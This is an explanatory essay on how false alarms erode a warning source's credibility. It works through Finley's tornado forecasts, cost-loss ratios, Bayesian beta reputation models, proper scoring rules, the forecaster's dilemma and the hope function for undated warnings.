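# How False Alarms Erode a Warning Source's Credibility: Formal Models and Evidence

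## False alarms, misses and the cost of heeding a warning

A false alarm is a warning whose stated period ends without the event. For example, a siren warns of a tornado within the next half-hour, and none comes. The people who took shelter have lost some time, and they may lose something more serious later if they ignore the next siren. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in compliance (taking the protective action when an alarm sounds) caused by earlier false alarms. It is named after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who shouts "wolf" for amusement until the villagers stop coming, and who then meets a real wolf.

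Systematic study of the effect began with *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), which reports a series of laboratory experiments on how false alarms affect people's fear and their efforts to protect themselves. In the basic set-up, Breznitz gave participants three warnings over three minutes before an electric shock was due, and let them act to protect themselves at any time before it.

Meteorologists worry about losing credibility through false alarms whenever they decide whether to issue a warning. Economists have modeled advisers who fear losing their audience, and people who warn of dangers from artificial intelligence now have the same worry. To judge how much a false alarm should reduce trust in any of these warners, we need to know roughly how many false alarms a good one would give, and for rare events that number is surprisingly high.

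### The four outcomes

On any given occasion a source either warns or stays silent, and the event either happens or does not. That makes four possible outcomes. One of the oldest records of them comes from Sergeant John Finley, who in the 1880s forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives the totals:

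| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **No warning** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The base rate is how often the event happens, before any warning is taken into account: 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%.
- The hit rate is the share of real events that the source warned of: 28 out of 51, or 55%.
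- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe occasions on which the source warned anyway: 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%.
- Precision is the share of warnings that came true: 28 out of 100, or 28%. One minus precision is the false-alarm ratio, here 72%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe days on which an alarm is raised, and the false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false. Some writers use one name for the other. Finley raised an alarm on only 2.6% of safe days, but 72% of his alarms were false. An audience is likely to notice the 72%, because people remember the alarms and do not count the safe days without one.

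Finley preferred to count his correct silences along with his hits, and claimed to be right 96.6% of the time. A critic named Gilbert pointed out in 1884 that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Finley did have skill, though. As Stephenson shows, a forecaster who issued 100 tornado warnings at random over the same occasions could expect about two hits, while Finley had 28. The chance of a tornado was 1.8% overall, 28% when Finley warned of one, and 0.9% when he did not. Credibility here means how far a warning moves the audience's belief, and on this record Finley deserved a fair amount of it.

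### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the skill of the warner. Write *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. True alarms then make up a share *Hb* of all occasions and false alarms a share *F*(1 − *b*), so that

precision = *Hb* / [*Hb* + *F*(1 − *b*)].

Even for an excellent detector, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of alarms that are true (its precision) depends on how often the event happens. If the event happens on half of all occasions, 95% of the alarms are true. If it happens on one occasion in a hundred, precision drops to 16%, or about five false alarms for each true one. At one in a thousand, it is below 2%, with more than fifty false alarms for each true one. Precision falls, though the detector is the same, because a rarer event leaves more safe occasions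 for each event, and any of them can produce a false alarm.

The formula also shows that most of a source's alarms are true only if *H*/*F* exceeds (1 − *b*)/*b*. For an event with a base rate of 1%, the source must be more than 99 times as likely to warn when the event is coming as when it is not. Finley's *H*/*F* was about 21.

Modern tornado warnings use radar but still resemble Finley's in this respect. Forecasters in the United States warn of about seven tornadoes in ten, and about three warnings in four are false alarms, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. Local records can be much worse than the national one. Lim and colleagues matched survey respondents in the southeastern states to five years of county records and found that about 30% lived in counties where no tornado warning had come true. Those records made the warning source look useless, even though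 the warnings came from the same national service as everyone else's.

According to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), the service aims for its warnings to cover at least 72% of the average tornado's track, with a false-alarm ratio no higher than 71%. It can therefore meet its false-alarm goal with more than two false alarms for every warning that comes true. It met that goal in nine of the twelve years that Bewley and colleagues examined, but repeatedly fell short on detection.

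Canadian forecasters do worse on both counts. In 2023 and 2024 they warned of 36% of tornadoes, and 81% of their warnings were false, according to the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025). The project's researchers still recommend issuing more warnings, provided the false-alarm ratio does not rise much, and they rank cutting false alarms below making sure that every strong tornado has a warning.

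### The cost-loss rule

That ranking makes sense if a miss costs much more than a false alarm. The cost-loss model, which goes back at least to work by Ångström in 1922, is the standard way to quantify this. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets it out for users of weather forecasts. Protecting yourself costs *C*, whether or not the event happens. If you don't protect yourself, you lose *L* if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

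Suppose the event has probability *p*. Protection costs *C* for certain, and going without it costs *pL* on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost-loss ratio. Roulston and Smith calculate it for the fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour each at $10 an hour, or $60, and losing three sheep at $200 each would cost $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false. In the story, people stopped responding at about 67%, which Roulston and Smith take as a sign that the villagers had never done this calculation.

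The same calculation gives a limit on how many false alarms are worth tolerating. An audience that responds to *n* false alarms and one true one incurs a total cost of (*n* + 1)*C* and avoids a loss of *L*. It comes out ahead if *n* is less than *L*/*C* − 1 and breaks even if *n* equals that number. When the loss is 100 times the cost, the limit is 99 false alarms for each true one.

Real ratios are often low. Richardson collects several from studies of people who make decisions by the weather, and the break-even numbers follow from them:

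| Decision | Cost-loss ratio | False alarms per true alarm at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Loading fuel on aircraft | 0.01 to 0.12 | 99 to about 7 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02 to 0.05 | 49 to 19 |
| Drying raisins | 0.03 | about 32 |
| Gritting winter roads | 0.125 | 7 |

These figures are upper limits, and a sensible warner will usually stay well below them. A boy who shouts whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely will sometimes be 40% or 90% sure, and those alarms are correct more often. If his probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the ones above his threshold would average 55%, and only 45% of his alarms would be false. The share of false alarms approaches 90% only when nearly all his alarms are just above the threshold, which is roughly the situation with rare events. *L* includes only the loss that protection would prevent. If running to the hillside saves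 half the sheep that would otherwise die, the cost-loss ratio doubles to 0.2 and the limit falls from nine false alarms per correct one to four.

Whether a user should heed the warnings in Finley's table depends on how large the user's loss would be relative to the cost of protection. For a farmer whose loss is ten times that cost, heeding all 100 warnings costs 100 units, where one unit is the cost of protecting once, and the 23 misses cost another 230, for a total of 330. Never protecting costs 510, so the farmer should heed the warnings even though 72% of them are false. A neighbor whose loss is only twice the cost of protection should ignore them, because heeding them would cost 146 and never protecting would cost 102.

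### How often to warn, and whose costs count

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI and writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, uses this asymmetry to criticize how people talk about crying wolf. If the carnage is a hundred times worse than the bother of responding, Grace argues, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. Yet people treat a single warning that has not come true so far as an embarrassment, even if its period has not ended. Those who see a real danger then keep quiet, to save their one chance for "the most undeniably big, bad, real wolf". One reader of Grace's post described this attitude as a refusal to prepare for a catastrophe until one is more than 99.9% sure of it. By the cost-loss rule, that is reasonable only if preparing is almost as bad as the catastrophe.

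Grace acknowledges that someone who warns of unlikely events can always say, when nothing happens, that the event was unlikely, and that this excuse cannot justify an unlimited number of false alarms. To address this, Grace proposes collecting people's predictions and scoring them properly.

A stronger reply is that the shepherd may accept 99 false alarms for each real wolf, but the village may not. Suppose the sheep are worth 100 times the effort of responding to the shepherd, but only ten times the effort to the neighbors who do the running. The shepherd wants to shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, while the neighbors want to hear about it only above 10%. At a 5% chance, each unit of effort saves the shepherd five units on average but saves the neighbors only half a unit, so they lose by coming. If the shepherd keeps shouting at that level, the neighbors will eventually stop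 coming, even when the chance is 90%. The argument for frequent warnings therefore holds in full only where the warner and the audience have similar stakes, or where the warner uses the audience's ratio. It seems to me an open question how often that is true outside weather forecasting, where someone has at least tried to measure the ratios.

A warner can avoid part of this problem by giving the probability and leaving the decision to the listener. Richardson argues that no single threshold suits every user of a weather forecast, so forecasters should publish well-calibrated probabilities and let each user act when the probability exceeds their own cost-loss ratio. Villagers who hear only a cry of "wolf" can't do this, because the boy has already chosen the threshold for them.

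Stating a probability does not help if the audience hears it as a plain alarm. In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing, and conclude that his probabilities are wrong. Fewer come the second time and none come the third, when there is a wolf and it eats them all. Woods concludes that we should expect many false alarms before an improbable catastrophe, and that they are not strong evidence against it. The arithmetic supports this, since if each cry really carries a 5% chance, the first two will both come to nothing about 90% of the time. The post also lists H1N1 among the scares that never became global pandemics, but the World Health Organization did declare it a pandemic in 2009, though it was milder than many had feared.

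A commenter on the parable asked what exactly the boy was claiming. He might mean that there is a 5% chance of a wolf on any evening. That is a standing risk, so villagers who run to the hillside each time he repeats it have misunderstood him; if 5% is above the village's cost-loss ratio, they should build a fence. Or he might shout "wolf" whenever a particular noise makes him at least 5% sure there is one. The commenter thought villagers would understandably tune that out, as people do with car alarms. Whether they would be right to do so depends on the stakes. A 5% alarm is not worth answering if only a few sheep are at risk and the cost-loss ratio is 0.1, but it surely is if the villagers themselves may be eaten.

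### What an empty hillside can teach

Aesop's boy was lying. He was as likely to shout on a safe day as on a dangerous one, so his cries gave no information about wolves and the villagers were right to ignore him. Grace observes that "crying wolf" has now lost most of this suggestion of deceit and covers anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. But an honest boy who shouts at a 10% chance of a wolf will produce two false alarms in a row 81% of the time, and the villagers will then have seen almost the same thing from him as they would have seen from the liar.

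When the villagers find no wolf, they may draw any of three conclusions. The boy may be less competent than they thought, mistaking dogs for wolves and so having a higher false-alarm rate than they had assumed. He may be less honest, raising the alarm without believing there is a wolf. Or the danger may be smaller, because wolves are rarer in these hills than anyone supposed. But perhaps the villagers should conclude very little, since a well-judged warning of an unlikely event usually comes to nothing, and some wolves will have run off when they heard the villagers coming.

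A village with an incompetent or dishonest lookout can replace him and should keep its fences up. But if wolves are rare, a new lookout with better eyesight will still give mostly false alarms.

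## How an audience learns a warner's reliability from the record

Villagers can't observe the boy's precision directly, so they have to estimate it from how his earlier warnings turned out. After a few false alarms, they know only a little about it. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each outcome should change their estimate. The simplest models treat the frequency of wolves as known and leave out strategic behavior, such as the boy choosing his warnings based on how they will affect his reputation.

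### Counting true and false alarms

Suppose each of the boy's warnings has the same unknown chance of coming true, which is his precision. Before they hear any warnings, the villagers find some values more plausible than others. A beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient way to describe such a belief because *a* and *b* work like counts of true and false alarms that the villagers imagine having already seen. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each true alarm adds one to *a*, and each false alarm adds one to *b*. After *n* false alarms and no true one, the expected precision is therefore

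*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

By the cost-loss rule, the villagers should keep responding while this is at least *C*/*L*. Rearranging gives the number of false alarms they should tolerate before the first true one:

*n* ≤ *aL*/*C* − (*a* + *b*).

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the loss is ten times the cost of protection, villagers with this prior should tolerate eight false alarms. After the eighth their estimate is 1/10, exactly at the limit, and after the ninth it is 1/11. If the loss is 100 times the cost, they should tolerate 98. Other priors give very different answers:

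| Prior belief about precision | Mean | Tolerated at *L*/*C* = 10 | Tolerated at *L*/*C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 4 | 49 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 8 | 98 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 40 | 490 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 0 | 90 |
| Beta(29, 73), uniform plus Finley's record | 28% | 188 | 2,798 |

Statisticians use both of the first two priors to express ignorance, but the tolerances they give differ by a factor of two, so "eight" is not a precise answer. Villagers with a Beta(5, 5) prior expect the same reliability as those with a uniform prior but give that expectation five times the weight, so they tolerate five times as many false alarms. The last row describes an audience that started with a uniform prior and then watched Sergeant Finley issue 28 true tornado warnings and 72 false ones. Each true alarm raises the number of false alarms an audience tolerates by *L*/*C*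 − 1, the same break-even number as before, which is nine when *L*/*C* is ten.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this way of counting for online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate strangers. After *r* good ratings and *s* bad ones, the uniform-prior formula gives a trader's expected reliability as (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), so a seller with seven good ratings and one bad one gets 80%. The formula is still in common use, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives it as an example of a reputation model.

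People's beliefs move in the direction the beta formula predicts, but more slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks of ten rounds each. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After every round, participants saw whether it had been right and estimated its chance of being right next time. The researchers inferred the strength of each participant's prior from what they said they would think if the assistant's next answer proved right or wrong. Beliefs moved about half as far as the formula implied. An audience that updates this way would usually be slow to give up on a bad warner and just as slow to recognize a good one.

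Participants also carried their opinions from one task to the next. For every ten points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their starting estimate in the next was three points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from Bayesian reasoning. That seems too strict, since someone who encounters the same assistant in a new task has some reason to expect similar performance.

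### How stated confidence sets the price of a false alarm

If there is no wolf, that should count more against a boy who said he was sure there was one than against a boy who said there might be. Simple counting misses this difference because it treats all warnings alike.

Suppose the boy is one of two types. An informed boy's warnings come true with probability *p*. An indiscriminate boy shouts without regard to the danger, so his warnings come true only as often as wolves happen to be there, with probability *q*. His reputation is the probability the villagers give to his being informed. Each false alarm multiplies the odds of "informed" against "indiscriminate" by

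(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*),

and each true alarm multiplies them by *p*/*q*.

If an informed boy's alarms are right 80% of the time and an indiscriminate boy's 10%, each false alarm multiplies the odds that the boy is informed by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Two false alarms cut the odds by a factor of about 20, so an audience that started at even odds now puts the probability that he is informed below 5%. A true alarm multiplies the odds by eight, which is enough to offset one false alarm but not two.

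Now suppose the warnings concern a much less likely event, so that an informed boy would be right 5% of the time and an indiscriminate one 0.1%. Each false alarm multiplies the odds that the boy is informed by 0.95/0.999, a drop of about 5%. About 46 false alarms cut those odds tenfold, and a single true alarm multiplies them by 50, enough to offset about 78 false ones. The villagers in Woods's parable who gave up on the boy after two cries of "5% chance of wolf" should have reduced their odds by only about a tenth.

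How quickly false alarms erode a reputation therefore depends on how much confidence the warner claimed. Someone who claims 80% confidence can lose a reputation after two false alarms, while for someone who claims 5% it takes dozens. This protects honest people who warn of improbable events, but also charlatans. If an indiscriminate warner claims 5% confidence and issues one warning a year, the audience may need most of a lifetime to find out.

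Compliance also depends on how large the audience's loss is relative to its cost. Starting from even odds, an audience whose loss is five times its cost should respond to the 80% warner after one false alarm but not after two. An audience whose loss is 100 times its cost should keep responding to the 5% warner through 29 false alarms. By then the warner's reputation has fallen to about 19%, but the next warning still has slightly more than a 1% chance of coming true.

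An audience can badly misjudge a warner by taking his stated confidence too literally. For example, a boy might say he is 80% sure each time but be right only 30% of the time. After ten warnings, three of them true, villagers who assume he is either informed and right 80% of the time or uninformed and right 10% of the time will put the odds at about 73 to 1 against his being informed. They will give his next warning about an 11% probability of being true. Villagers who ignored his claims and simply counted, starting from a uniform prior, would say 33%. If their loss is five times the cost of protection, they should keep responding to him, because he is three times as reliable as someone shouting at random, but they should discount his stated probabilities.

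Trust can also fall when a warning arrives, before anyone knows whether it is correct. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) models a listener who puts some weight on a source's stated accuracy and the rest on another explanation of its messages. The two-type model is a case of this model. Each message shifts weight toward the explanation under which it was more likely. In their example, a reader gets an email from a work acquaintance asking for money and suspects a scam because the request is so unusual.

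The effect can be large. Suppose a siren's operators state that it sounds on 10% of dangerous occasions and 0.1% of safe ones, and that the danger has a base rate of 1%. When the siren sounds, a listener who fully believes them should think the danger about 50% likely. A listener who is 90% sure they are right, but otherwise suspects a faulty siren that sounds on 10% of all occasions, should estimate about 8%. If the operators had stated 1% and 0.01%, the likelihood ratio would be the same, but the doubtful listener's estimate would drop to about 2%, because a siren designed to sound so rarely has probably malfunctioned when it does.

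### Misses and correct silences

Two lookouts have each raised ten alarms, all of them false. One has watched for 20 nights and the other for 2,000, and no wolf has come near either. Villagers who start from a uniform prior and remember only the alarms will estimate the precision of both lookouts at 1/12. This estimate ignores the nights when each lookout correctly kept quiet, which number 10 for the first and 1,990 for the second.

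To use that information, the villagers have to learn the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, with a beta distribution for each. On nights with a wolf, a hit raises the estimated hit rate and a miss lowers it. On safe nights, a false alarm raises the estimated false-alarm rate and a correct silence lowers it. From uniform priors, the expected false-alarm rate is 11/22, or 50%, for the first lookout and 11/2,002, or 0.55%, for the second. No wolf has come yet, so both estimated hit rates stay at 50%. The first lookout's next alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds of a wolf, while the second lookout's next alarm should multiply them by 91. That factor depends partly on the second lookout's hit rate, which remains a guess until a wolf comes.

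Misses matter because they determine what the audience can infer from silence. If Finley had issued the same 100 warnings but missed 500 tornadoes instead of 23, his precision would still have been 28%. But the chance of a tornado when he gave no warning would have been about 16%, so a farmer whose potential loss was ten times the cost of protection should have protected himself every day.

The two rates also carry over better to new places than precision does, because precision drops wherever the event is rarer. If Finley had moved to a region with fewer tornadoes and kept both rates the same, people who judged him by his precision would have thought he was getting worse.

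A single accuracy score can hide the difference between false alarms and misses. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with databases of film casts. One source lists one correct actor and omits two. Another lists two correct actors and a wrong one, and omits one. Each is right about two of the four names, so they get the same accuracy score, even though only the second lists a wrong name. The paper therefore estimates the rates of false listings and omissions separately. A single score could likewise fail to distinguish a cautious warner who misses things from an alarmist.

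In a simulation of flood warnings by Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), published in *Socio-meteorology*, public trust rises by a fixed step after a hit, falls after a miss or a false alarm, and stays the same when no warning comes and no flood follows. If all the steps were equal, Finley would have gained 28 steps of trust and lost 95, despite 2,680 correct silences. In one run, a series of false alarms reduced trust so much that a flood twelve years later, though correctly warned of, did more damage than in a version without the trust effect. Sawada and colleagues wrote that effect into the rules, so the result isn't evidence that false alarms really have it. In the simulation, trust matters more where floods are rare, because forecasters there get few chances to earn it back.

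People can learn a source's hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, at least when they get clear feedback. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked 123 people to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better, using reports from imaginary news stations. Each report gave five experts' endorsements. One station was helpful, one was random and one usually pointed to the wrong policy. The experts at a fourth station endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% when it was not, like an alarmist with a high hit rate and a high false-alarm rate. After 28 rounds with feedback, participants on average trusted the helpful station, gave little weight to the random one and reversed the advice of the misleading one.

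Participants had more trouble with the biased station. When three of its five experts endorsed blue, the chance that blue was better was only about 19%, because the station would normally have produced more blue endorsements if the blue policy were good. Participants put the chance close to 50% on average, which suggests they noticed the bias but didn't correct for it enough.

An audience that learns a source's bias can get much more information from its forecasts. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov, 2026) models a forecaster whose method mixes evidence with a persistent tendency, such as predicting high numbers. In its numerical example, a forecast from an unfamiliar source reduces a customer's expected squared error by 8%. The reduction is 37% if the customer has already seen one forecast that the same method produced from thinner evidence. The customer can now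 subtract much of the source's slant, even though they don't think the source has become more competent. Villagers could do the same with a boy who says "wolf" whenever he is 10% sure, once they know that is what he means.

### Warners who change

The beta model assumes that a source's precision is constant, so a false alarm from ten years ago counts as much as yesterday's. This can greatly overstate how many false alarms an audience should tolerate. According to the table of priors, an audience that had seen Finley's record, and whose loss is ten times its cost, should tolerate 188 false alarms in a row. But if his precision were still 28%, the chance of even 25 consecutive false alarms would be only about one in 3,700. The audience should suspect long before the 188th that his precision had fallen.

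Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by adding a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new rating, they multiply the old counts by λ. At λ = 1 the audience forgets nothing. At λ = 0.9 it remembers the equivalent of about ten recent ratings. If a trader gets 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones, the trader's expected reliability is 50% without forgetting. With λ = 0.9 it is 14%, which is surely closer to what the next customer should expect.

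If the discounted record of Finley's audience has the same mix of true and false warnings as the full record, then with λ = 0.9 and the same stakes, the audience's tolerance drops from 188 false alarms to 25.

Forgetting also helps bad warners. With λ = 0.9 and a uniform prior, even an endless run of false alarms can't push the estimate below 1/12, so an audience whose loss is 100 times its cost would never stop responding. Villagers who have never met the boy, and whose loss is ten times their cost, would tolerate 15 false alarms instead of the eight they would tolerate without forgetting. The forgetting factor should therefore match how quickly the source really changes. People have good reason to discount a weather service's old mistakes if it has just installed better radar, but not if it has merely announced a fresh start.

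Experiments on advice suggest that people track how changeable a source is. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, players who had consistently helpful advisers judged the advisers' intentions to be stable and gave their advice more weight. In the model in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, players' choices follow the evidence less predictably when they think an adviser's intentions are volatile.

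### Correlated warnings, selective memory and disputed outcomes

This arithmetic treats each warning as a separate test, which it often isn't. If a lookout mistakes one neighbor's dog for a wolf on ten evenings, he has made one mistake ten times. Starting from a uniform prior, villagers who count ten false alarms estimate his precision at 8%, and those who count one estimate it at 33%. The second estimate is closer to the truth if the neighbor has moved away with the dog. Correlated successes cause the opposite error, because someone who predicts the same crash in ten newspaper columns has been right only once. Jøsang and Ismail rule out counting the same feedback twice, but their formula can't be used to tell when two warnings rest on the same mistake.

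The audience may also remember some outcomes better than others. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a version of the beta model to the trust ratings of 39 people who worked with simulated drones that detected threats. Their version gives successes a weight *w* and failures a weight *v*. For most participants, failures had the larger weight. If a source is right with probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

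*rw* / [*rw* + (1 − *r*)*v*].

More experience therefore doesn't remove the distortion. With Guo and Yang's illustrative weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a forecaster with Finley's precision of 28% would settle at about 13%. A farmer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 would then stop heeding warnings that are worth heeding. However, the ratings measured trust in the drones, and someone might reasonably dislike failures without misjudging how common they are.

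How much trust a source loses after an error can also depend on luck. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to recognize pictures with the help of an automated aid. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, although the aid had made the same kind of error either way. If warnings work similarly, a false alarm that leads to an expensive evacuation will reduce trust in the forecaster more than one that everybody ignored.

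Publishing a warner's record may do little to change how people respond to its warnings. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI advised people on whether the answer was "over 21" or "under 21". The researchers told some participants how accurate each kind of recommendation was. Those participants later estimated the accuracy of "over 21" recommendations at 71% on average, closer to the true 73% than the other group's 65%. But they responded to the AI's recommendations in much the same way as the other group.

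Reliability is hardest to judge when people disagree about what happened. An undated warning may never be counted, and people may dispute the outcome of even a dated one. Suppose two villagers start with uniform priors and hear five warnings whose outcomes are in dispute. Using the same correct arithmetic, the villager who counts all five as true estimates the boy's precision at 86%, while the one who counts them all as false estimates it at 14%.

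Schulz and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 111 people saw the votes of an independent panel instead of learning for certain which policy was better. Each panel member was right 75% of the time. An ideal Bayesian learner would have done almost as well with these votes as with full feedback, but the participants did noticeably worse. On average, they no longer detected the bias of the station that favored blue.

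Outside the laboratory there may be no independent panel, and people then judge a source by whether it agrees with what they already think. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) model an audience that compares each report with its own reasoning or experience. Small biases in that reasoning can lead to large differences in which sources people trust. They also find that hearing from a wider range of sources may not narrow these differences, because each person still judges every source by the same biased reasoning.

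## Scoring warnings that are undated, conditional or improbable

To update their trust in the boy, the villagers must judge whether each of his earlier warnings was right. That is easy if he says there is a wolf on the hillside now. It is harder if he says there is a 5% chance of one, that a wolf will come some day, or that one will come unless the village mends its fence. Warnings about rare disasters often take one of these forms, and some combine them.

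### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance may have been right even if the period ends without it and the warning counts as a false alarm. A scoring rule accounts for this by penalizing each forecast according to both the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both.

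| Stated chance | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for people who dismissed a disaster that then happened. A forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score only about a tenth worse than a forecast of 5%, but a logarithmic score more than twice as bad. A forecast of zero gets an infinite logarithmic penalty.

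Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by saying what they really believe. To see this for the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but says *p*. The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *p* = *q*, so exaggerating or playing down the danger worsens the expected score. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the gap between *p* and the outcome, a forecaster who believed in a 5% chance would expect a penalty of 0.095 for forecasting 5% and only 0.05 for forecasting zero. Under that rule, forecasters would do best to forecast zero for every danger they thought less than 50% likely.

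A single outcome says very little about a 5% warning. Suppose one forecaster says 5%, another says 1%, and the audience thinks them equally likely to be right. If nothing happens, the audience can compare them in the same way as the informed and the indiscriminate boy, and should now be 49% confident in the 5% forecaster and 51% in the other. To favor the 1% forecaster by ten to one, it would need

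ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 56

non-events in a row. A single event would favor the 5% forecaster by five to one, enough to cancel 39 non-events. The logarithmic score keeps track of all this, because the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. After 56 non-events the totals are 2.87 and 0.56, and the difference of 2.31 corresponds to odds of ten to one.

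The 56 occasions must be independent, and at one a year the test would take 56 years. A forecaster can shorten the test by giving probabilities for many unrelated events, although one well calibrated on elections and harvests may still judge volcanoes poorly.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

A proper score encourages honesty only if someone applies it to every forecast, including those for periods when nothing happened. The public usually judges forecasts after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis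 of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight. To know whether they deserved it, we would also have to count the crises they predicted that never came.

If people judge forecasters only on disasters, the best strategy is always to predict disaster, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch and colleagues demonstrate it with a simulated, partly predictable quantity, which could stand for the height of a river. A competent forecaster makes the best use of the available information. An "extremist" has the same information but adds two and a half standard deviations to every forecast. Over all occasions, the competent forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the competent forecaster's error is 2.12 and the extremist's is 1.61. The extremist also scores better on these outcomes if both forecasters give probabilities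 and the judges use the logarithmic score.

Very high outcomes usually include some unforeseeable bad luck, so honest forecasts tend to fall short of them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. Even a well-calibrated demand forecast will usually look too low on such days, because a shop tends to sell out when demand is unusually high. The problem is worst where events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the competent forecaster won even on the extreme outcomes when the quantity was highly predictable.

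An audience can create this incentive by ignoring only some of the quiet periods. If it checks every disaster but only one quiet period in ten, a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 5% gets the best average Brier score by saying 34%. Villagers who remember only the false alarms make the opposite mistake, which encourages the boy to keep quiet.

The remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. For example, the audience can collect every time someone said 5% and check whether the event followed about one time in twenty. Precision works this way because it covers all of a source's warnings. The hit rate covers only real events, so anyone can raise it to 100% by warning every day. Lerch and colleagues also describe proper scoring rules that give more weight to extremes. These rules penalize a forecaster for giving too high a probability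 to an extreme outcome even when none occurs, and the competent forecaster again beat the extremist under them.

### Warnings without a date

An undated warning never becomes a false alarm, however long the event fails to occur, because it has no deadline. The audience can still score it if the warner says how likely the event is by various dates. Those probabilities form a distribution over waiting times, and each year without the event is some evidence about whether that distribution is right.

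Suppose a warner gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the next 20 years, with each year equally likely. Picture 40 equally likely slots, of which 20 stand for the years and 20 for the event not happening in that time. Five quiet years remove five slots. Of the 35 that are left, 15 stand for years still to come, so the chance has fallen to 15/35, or about 43%. In general, if the chance was *L*₀ over *n* years, then after *i* quiet years it is

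*L*ᵢ = *L*₀(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*₀).

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, call this the hope function, since it also describes the hopes of someone looking for a lost letter in one drawer after another. They give a second formula for the chance of success at the very next step, *L*₀/(*n* − *iL*₀), which rises as the search goes on:

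| Quiet years so far | Chance of the event in the rest of the 20 years | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

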